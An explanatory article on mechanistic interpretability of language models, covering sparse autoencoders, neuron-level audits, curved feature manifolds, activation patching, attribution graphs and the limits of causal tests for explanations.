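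A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, applied the method to the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, using three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The share of dead entries rose with dictionary size, from 2 percent to 35 percent and then 65 percent. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live features, so Amodei's figure of over 30 million must include dead entries.

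The best-known entry was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also for pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When they fixed this entry at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. The intervention shows that the direction affects what the model writes, but it shows less about what the direction does in ordinary use, where its value is never nearly that high. Zvi recounts in *i am the golden gate bridge* that the researchers also compared features with neurons in this larger model and again found neurons harder to interpret.

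By 2024 the case for directions over neurons looked strong, but later work made researchers less sure of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. For example, an entry for "God" might become active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to God. There is also no correct size for a dictionary. A larger one often splits a feature into several narrower ones, and neither the loss nor the ratings show when to stop enlarging it. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the entries are parts of the model or partly products of the tool.

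### The return of the neuron

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders. "Sparse" here means that a few units account for most of the effect on a given answer. They then traced circuits directly through neurons, without sparse autoencoders. *NeuronScope*, from the same month, instead starts from "widespread polysemanticity" and uses several cooperating AI agents to sort each neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and describe each one.

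In October Cammarata re-examined the neuron that had most weakened the case for treating individual neurons as units of representation. It is number 55 in a late layer of InceptionV1, Google's image-recognition model from 2014. In a 2020 paper, he, Chris Olah and others said it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to V shapes, because a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he had studied the model for thousands of hours, but he says he saw this within about five seconds of asking what the pictures had in common.

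The new description fits cases that "cats and cars" doesn't. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times adds that it doesn't respond to the face of a Dobermann or the shell of a snail. These cases are better evidence for the description than the pictures it was written to explain, because it could have failed on them. On 30 October, though, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This claim is weaker than calling the neuron a pure shape detector, which would respond to a V cut out of cardboard just as it does to a cat.

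If most odd mixtures of meanings come from recursive generalization, as Cammarata argues, a neuron's meanings should be connected even when they look unrelated. In an example thezvi quotes, one neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", and he reports that translating the Bengali revealed the same connection.

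Such cases show that some apparent mixtures come from researchers not looking hard enough. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes most of them to this and to poor network design. When he retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to 99 or 100 percent.

### What the audits counted

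Cammarata counts neuron poles separately because of how current models compute a neuron. Many of them, including the Qwen models he studied, replace the simple formula for a neuron with a product:

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vectors $g$ and $u$ are learned weights. The left-hand factor is a gate, which is near zero unless $g \cdot h$ is large and positive. The other factor can be positive or negative. The neuron adds $n$ times a fixed output direction to the residual stream, so it can push the model along that direction or against it. These are the neuron's two poles, and they may have different functions.

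In the Qwen3-32B audit, Cammarata estimated that 90 percent of poles had one main job and about 7 percent had two related jobs. He didn't yet understand another 2 to 4 percent. The share of whole neurons with one main job on each side would be lower, at 81 percent if a neuron's two poles were independent.

The figures also depend on how strong an activation must be for the auditor to count it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It responds to one subject if only strong activations count, and to several loosely related ones if weak activations count too. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much and says he kept one because early readers wanted a rough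 number.

Readers then compared the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent from his 2023 OpenAI project. He has also gone back to that project's model, GPT-2 XL, which produced a third figure. Each of the three figures measures something different.

| Model and year | What was examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | a short explanation captures over half the variance in the neuron's activity | 1.7% |
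| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | random sample of 500 neurons | the neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | the pole has one main job | about 90% |

The criterion matters much more than sample size, since chance would move a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron, and a model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity. Only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variance.

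A neuron can have one obvious meaning and still fail that test. Imagine one that responds at strength 10 to the word "Titanic", which makes up one token in 10,000, and at strength 0.2 to half of all tokens, for no reason anyone can find. The strong responses and the weak ones each contribute about 0.01 to the variance. An explanation that perfectly predicted the responses to "Titanic" would therefore account for only about half the variance, which is borderline under the 2023 criterion but passes easily under the 2026 one. The AI tools that help researchers write explanations have also improved a great deal. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent comes from the criterion and the tools, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed. For this reason thezvi, though impressed by the work, says that nobody has shown an "apples-to-apples jump" from 1.7 to 90 percent.

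### Objections and further evidence

Nanda's main complaint, according to IBTimes UK, is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the neurons it presents as having a single meaning still look polysemantic to him. With enough ingenuity, a person can find a common theme in almost anything. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which turn out to be made in Italy. He uses the example to show that seemingly unrelated things can have a common theme, but it also shows that a proposed theme needs to be tested. If "made in Italy" is right, the neuron should respond to Italian shoes and not to German sports cars.

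Cammarata had answered part of this in the essay. He would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and he cares less about the number of meanings than about why they share a neuron. That is a reasonable research question, but by favoring it he concedes much of Nanda's point about the headline number. Head Topics also reports the objection that labels for neurons don't explain how neurons connect into circuits, and notes that the work hasn't been peer-reviewed.

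OpenAI staff gave the warmest praise. One observer quoted by thezvi contrasted their excitement with the view of interpretability researchers, who thought the work was fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not repeat the audit behind the 90 percent figure. Its evidence is better, however, because it consists of interventions and predictions.

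They began by switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9 percent. A rise from 2 to 2.06, for example, would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 percent. The strong activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on them. But an average can hide damage to particular skills, and the paper has a section on restoring the model's reasoning with one class of activations.

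Tigges and colleagues next traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's behaviour into "modes" according to these connections. This is a better criterion than a shared theme because it depends on how the network uses the neuron rather than on what a person finds similar. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

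Finally, the researchers had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons and tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. A model that had read only a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is easier than it sounds, because a passage about the Titanic, for example, looks nothing like most random text. If a neuron were active in one passage out of 1,000 and the errors fell evenly on both kinds of text, only about one in 54 of the passages the model picked out would actually activate the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activity that a model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10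 billion tokens.

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided support from outside Goodfire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done the most to popularise sparse autoencoders. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron contributes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer John. The texts that activate this neuron would look unrelated, and the automated description of them doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

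This evidence makes it hard to argue that neurons in current language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. It doesn't show that neurons are the only useful units, and it has little bearing on the residual stream, which has no neurons.

### Features that curve

The linear hypothesis treats a feature as something that is present to a greater or lesser degree. Some properties don't work like that. The days of the week come in a cycle, and in some networks they lie in a circle on a plane in the space of activations. If day $k$ runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, its position on the plane is

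$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* explains the advantage: one fixed rotation turns any day into the next. It also takes Sunday to Monday, whereas a model that kept the days on a straight line would need a special step to get back to the start. (Small networks that learn clock arithmetic arrive at similar circles.)

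Engels and colleagues described such circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) and tested whether models use them. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed the activations only within the plane of the circle. The answers changed accordingly.

A linear probe can miss this kind of structure. On the circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days because those two are neighbours, but no straight line in the plane can separate Monday and Thursday from the rest. A researcher who used a linear probe to look for that pair in the plane would conclude that the information was missing, although position in the plane identifies every day exactly.

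*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, describes a more elaborate case. To write text with a fixed line length, a language model has to keep count of the characters so far in the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position on a manifold (a smooth shape), in this case a twisting curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions of the residual stream. A second curve represents the length of the line. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match up when the line is nearly full, and the model then computes whether the next word will fit.

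The twists in the curve keep neighbouring counts close together but distinguishable, using only a few dimensions. If the 150 possible counts lay on a straight line, neighbouring counts would be almost impossible to tell apart unless the line were very long. If each count had its own direction, the model would need 150 dimensions, and 41 would be no closer to 42 than to 140.

Goodfire published several papers on such shapes in May 2026, including *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* and *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*. The circle for days of the week shows why it helps to steer along a curve. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the circle's centre, and at the midpoint the activations are only 22 percent of their usual distance from the centre. Such activations never occur in normal use, and they barely indicate any day. The midpoint of the curved path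 is instead between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Activations can still be sums, because the circle lies in a plane and the model can add that plane's contribution to the contributions of everything else. But the circle contradicts the stronger claim that each feature has just one direction. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders, which can cover a curve with many separate dictionary entries. Seven entries could reconstruct the days of the week perfectly without showing that Tuesday comes after Monday. In 2025 Michaud and colleagues showed, in a theoretical model of how autoencoders scale, that curved features can use up so many entries that the dictionary finds far fewer features than it has entries. The billion features that a small model is guessed to contain could therefore include many pieces of the same curves.

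Goodfire's own researchers do not expect neurons to be the right unit in every part of a model. Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, predicts in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that different parts will need different tools. He expects researchers to use a method that finds small subspaces of several dimensions for the residual stream, and one that decomposes the weights for attention. He considers the MLP layers fairly sparse and already tractable.

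### Which measurements would decide

To resolve the dispute over neurons, researchers need to check the people and AI systems that write the labels. They could create fake neurons by combining the strongest examples from two real neurons, mix these in with real ones, and see how often the labellers find one main function for a fake. If this happened for half of the fakes, the 90 percent figure for Qwen3-32B would be weak evidence, but a rate near zero would remove most of the reason for Nanda's worry about loose definitions. Tigges and colleagues use a similar safeguard by comparing neurons with random directions in the network.

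Researchers could distinguish superposition from recursive generalization by saving copies of a model throughout training and tracking how a neuron acquires its meanings. If Cammarata is right, each new meaning should be close to an older one when it appears. They could also examine how later components use the neuron. If two unrelated features share it in superposition, those components have to combine its activity with that of other neurons to distinguish the features. If they respond to the neuron the same way in both cases, the network treats the two meanings as one.

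Researchers also need to compare neurons and dictionary entries on equal terms, in the same MLP layer of the same model. Both methods would be limited to the same number of active units per token and the same number of words to describe each unit. Researchers would then measure how well the model still works with only those units, and how well the descriptions predict activity on near misses, such as texts about other shipwrecks for a Titanic neuron. Arora and colleagues have started on the first measurement. The comparison should include weak activations, because a method that ignores them will look better than it is.

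The decisive test for a curve is to move the activations to a point on it that the researcher has not observed. If the character count is really a position on a curve, a researcher who has mapped the curve with counts of 40 and 50 should be able to move the activations along it to 45 and get a line break in the right place. If that works no better than switching between separate entries for 40 and 50, the curve is only a convenient way to plot those entries.

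## Whether the explanations found are true of the model

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In the Danube prompt, an attention head might copy information about the river to the final "the", including the countries it crosses, even though only the sea it flows into is needed to predict the next word. A probe for countries would then succeed even if no later component used that information.

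A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving each input a random label, training a second probe of the same kind on those labels, and subtracting its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. If the real probe scores 95 percent and the one trained on random labels scores 90, most of the real probe's score reflects how much such a probe can memorise. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, which researchers can only test by changing the activations.

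### Patching one pair of prompts

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Danube flows into the" and "The Rhine flows into the". Suppose the tokenizer splits both rivers' names into two pieces, so that the prompts line up token by token. The researcher also needs a number for the answer. A common choice is the difference between two of the model's output scores, $M = z_{\text{Black}} - z_{\text{North}}$. With invented values for $M$, the procedure goes like this:

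1. Run the Danube prompt. $M$ is 5, which makes "Black" about 148 times as likely as "North".
2. Run the Rhine prompt and save all its activations. $M$ is −4.
3. Run the Danube prompt again, but overwrite one vector, for example the residual stream after layer 10 at the second piece of the river's name, with the vector from the same place in the Rhine run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Read $M$ again. Say it is now −2.2.

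The effect of the patch is the drop in $M$:

$$s = M(\text{Danube}) - M(\text{Danube, patched}) = 5 - (-2.2) = 7.2$$

The two prompts were 9 apart, so this one vector accounts for 80 percent of the difference between them. The researcher repeats the test for every layer and position, which takes 192 runs in the example model. The 32 runs for the first token, "The", are unnecessary because it comes before the river's name and so has the same activations in both prompts. If the effect is large at the river's name in early layers and at the final "the" in late layers, attention heads must have moved the information in the layers between, and patching heads one at a time can show which ones did.

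The choice of prompts limits what the test can find. Both prompts contain "flows into the", so the activations that make the model name a sea at all are much the same in both. Swapping them therefore has little effect on the answer, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

Redundancy is a harder problem. If two heads carry the river's name to the last position and either is enough, patching either one alone leaves the answer at "Black", and the researcher may conclude that neither matters. Only patching both at once would reveal them, and the example model's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. A patched run also combines activations that may never occur together in ordinary text. Grant and colleagues (2026) found that intervening always pushes activations away from their natural values, and that this is only sometimes harmless.

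### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

To find a whole circuit, researchers can patch the connections between components instead of the components. ACDC, an automatic method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each connection in turn and drops those that change $M$ by less than a chosen threshold. This takes one run per connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of patching the connection from component $i$ to component $j$:

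$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is what passes along the connection, "clean" is the Danube run and "corrupt" is the Rhine run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. The estimates rely on the effect being proportional to the change in $h_{ij}$, so they can be wrong when it isn't or when connections interact.

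A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if disabling it damages the behaviour, and *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour with everything else disabled. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Suppose the model gives the right sea an average probability of 90 percent. With the circuit's activations replaced by neutral values, such as averages over many texts, this falls to 18 percent. With everything outside the circuit replaced instead, it is 63 percent. Then

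$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{0.18}{0.90} = 0.8, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{0.63}{0.90} = 0.7$$

Neither number means much alone, since disabling the same number of random components also does damage. A circuit should also be *specific*, so disabling a circuit for rivers shouldn't also ruin the model's arithmetic. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour.

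Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is necessary and sufficient. An explanation also says what the parts do, so it has to meet a higher standard to be faithful. Someone could identify the right ten heads but say that they look up the river's mouth when they look up its region. Causal scrubbing tests what the explanation says about the parts. If only the river's mouth matters at some point in the model, replacing the activations there for the Danube with those for the Dnieper, which also reaches the Black Sea, should leave the answer unchanged.

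### Circuits made of features

Attention heads and MLP layers are coarse parts, and researchers still have to work out what each one does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented Anthropic's method for building circuits out of features.

They first train a *cross-layer transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations that it takes in. A transcoder takes in what an MLP layer reads and predicts what the layer will write, so it imitates a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

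$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of the features at that layer, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token.

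Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms equal to the transcoder's errors on that prompt and fix the attention weights at their values from the original model. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

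With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A source feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$ to a target feature $t$. These contributions are the arrows of an *attribution graph*, which runs from the prompt to the predicted token. Full graphs can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune them to about a tenth of their nodes. This reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

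### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

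The attribution graph contained both routes, a longer one and a shortcut. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

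They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the California features only promoted words connected with California, "Los Angeles" should have been at least as likely. The two-step account predicts Sacramento because the swap changes the state and leaves the request for a capital in place. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

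This is good evidence that Claude can take the two-step route on this prompt. It is weaker evidence about how much that route normally contributes to the answer, since a shortcut exists and the researchers pushed the features to a negative multiple of their ordinary values. Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer have to match the prediction. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

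### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases, their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Without error terms, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model and found that, with their largest transcoder, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50 percent of the time. They excluded easy tokens by using only cases where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the match should be better on ordinary text. It may be worse for a larger model, since the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the small model and 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

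In the graphs, these errors appear as nodes that influence the answer but have no explanation of their own. In one example graph from the small model, the researchers could trace 61 percent of the influence from the prompt to the answer entirely through features. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partial explanations, came to 80 percent. The graphs explain far less for some prompts. When Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin.

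The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed, but not that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Claude answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but it doesn't show how Claude matched 1945 with the question.

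Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of disturbing the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. When they disturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. One reason may be that the transcoder merges steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but it leaves out features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the layer-by-layer version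 showed. If this happens in the model too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

Several groups have since improved the method. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to explain attention in terms of features. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can be written as a sum with one term for each pair of features at the two positions. Draye and colleagues (2026) made attention patterns sparser, which leaves fewer components between one feature and the next. Wu and Barez (2026) adapted edge attribution patching to single prompts, which avoids the replacement model.

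Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons, but Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs were substantially worse when they used strongly active neurons instead of transcoder features. The two teams studied different models and used different measures, so neither result refutes the other.

Outsiders can check this work more easily than before. Anthropic has released tools that people have used on the open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

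### Random networks and random seeds

An explanation of what a model has learned shouldn't work equally well on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained models from the Pythia family of open language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three kinds of random ones. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced every parameter with random numbers of similar size. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

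Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 dictionary entries sampled from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text. In many settings, the scores for models with random weights were close to those for the trained model, and only the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well.

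The likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of its input's structure. Each word produces its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find an entry for "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. But it stayed low in the random models, meaning that most entries responded to one or a few tokens.

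The test undermines the automated score, because features that only pick out particular words can still get a high average. It doesn't show that features from trained models are fake, and Heap and colleagues say that some clearly come from learned computation. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Reassuring results from small models may therefore not hold for large ones.

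A second test is to train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting values. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They paired the entries of the two dictionaries so that their directions were as similar as possible overall, then counted the close matches. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, about 30 percent of the features were shared.

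The other 70 percent could still be real. If the model has millions of features, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries may have found different subsets of them, or split the same broad feature in different ways. But in that case, nobody can treat one dictionary as a list of the model's concepts, or take the absence of an entry for deception as evidence that the model has no such feature.

Circuits vary in a similar way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common discovery method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. Other methods use a second language model to describe activations in words. The second model may instead reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then describe how a model would be likely to process that prompt. Its descriptions can be plausible but depend little on what the first model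 computed. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is severe and common in existing tools of this kind.

### Simple baselines

If sparse autoencoders find the model's own units, those units should be good for detecting concepts and for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. A 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

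Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. Steering with autoencoder features scored about 0.17. Even the crude method from the "cat" example, steering with a difference between average activations, did somewhat better at about 0.24. The earlier Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did not include comparisons of this kind.

The later paper *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* reached a different conclusion from AxBench. Part of the disagreement is about how to choose features. In 2025 Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that the features that respond to a concept are often different from those that make the model write about it. Steering with autoencoders worked two to three times better when they kept only the second kind. AxBench's low scores may therefore reflect poor selection as well as poor features. Choosing features by their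 labels doesn't solve this problem, because labels usually describe what activates a feature rather than how it affects the model's output.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from testing whether autoencoders help detect harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the activations detected them almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave autoencoder research lower priority, although it found autoencoders fairly helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

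These two results concern how useful the features are, so they are only indirect evidence against the features being real. An accurate description of a model may still be a poor tool for controlling it. But people had offered better detection and control as the main evidence that the features were real. Without that evidence, the case depends more on the features having readable labels, which random networks can also produce.

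### Starting from an algorithm instead

Many critics of dictionaries prefer to write down an algorithm first and then look for its variables in the network. For the river prompts, the algorithm might look up the river's sea and then name it, and the variable would be the sea. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for the directions that store such a variable. Let $b$ be the activations from the Danube run and $s$ those from the Rhine run. The method changes $b$ to

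$$b' = b + R^\top (R s - R b)$$

The matrix $R$ has a few perpendicular rows of length one. The product $Rb$ gives a few numbers computed from the activations, and the formula replaces them with the Rhine's numbers and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, to make the edited runs give the answers that the algorithm predicts, in this case "North". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which the edited run gives the predicted answer.

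Supporters of dictionary learning object that this method finds only what researchers already thought to look for. It also needs carefully matched pairs of prompts, and researchers often try it at every layer, which makes chance successes more likely. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that the method can mislead by activating a pathway through the network that is dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the pathway does exist. Both may be right, since a pathway can exist but play no part in how the model usually answers.

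The other side says that learning a dictionary isn't free exploration either, because researchers fix the number of entries, choose the training text, and adjust the settings until the features look sensible. It also takes a lot of computing. Training Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of autoencoders that learn such dictionaries, took more than 20 percent as much computing as training GPT-3.

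In the Dallas case, researchers used a dictionary to find an explanation they hadn't needed to specify beforehand, then tested it with an intervention. The argument is more about what a successful intervention proves than about which tool is causal, since people can intervene on dictionary features too.

### When several explanations pass

A tiny network shows why it may prove less than it seems to. The network has to say whether two switches, $a$ and $b$, are in different positions, with 1 for up and 0 for down. It has four neurons:

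$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The network's output is $y = \tfrac12(n_1+n_2) + \tfrac12(n_3-2n_4)$, and it answers "different" when $y$ is above ¼. If $n_3$ and $n_4$ are set to 0, $y$ is ½ when the switches differ and 0 when they match, so every answer is still right. The same is true if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are set to 0 instead. One researcher could therefore report that the network checks whether either switch is higher than the other, while another could report that it counts the raised switches and makes a correction when both are up. Their circuits would share no neurons, and each would answer every case correctly.

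Both of them would see a problem if they tested for necessity, because removing either circuit changes no answer. But the test can't show what the neurons mean. $n_1$ could stand for "$a$ is up and $b$ is down" or for "$a$ is higher than $b$", which are equivalent unless a switch can stop halfway.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. It reports that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, that one circuit can have several valid interpretations, that several algorithms can reach perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and that one algorithm can fit several different parts of the network equally well. The objection to current practice can be set out in five steps:

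1. Researchers accept an explanation when it passes their causal tests.
2. In small networks, incompatible explanations pass those tests perfectly.
3. Incompatible explanations cannot all be true of the same network.
4. So passing the tests does not show that an explanation is true.
5. Large models have more parts and more candidate explanations, and nobody can check them all, so the problem is probably worse there.

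*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) extends the argument. Distributed alignment search allows only a linear map between the network and the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network. As long as different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that produce the required output, so the explanation describes the map rather than the network.

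They also showed this in practice on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

One reply is to reject step 3 for many of the cases. Two circuits can each be sufficient without being incompatible, and in the switch network both operate. This reply handles duplicate circuits, but not different algorithms that fit the same activations.

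Another reply, concerning step 1, is that the tests in these examples are too weak and better ones would eliminate most of the candidates. Barez and colleagues suggest that perfect results from very flexible maps probably depend on small test sets. Researchers using the linear method have found that structure "discovered" in random networks does not carry over meaningfully to new cases. This is the most practical reply, because anyone can hold back whole categories of input and test whether an explanation still holds for them. But it is incomplete, because Sutter and colleagues' proof also applies to maps that generalise.

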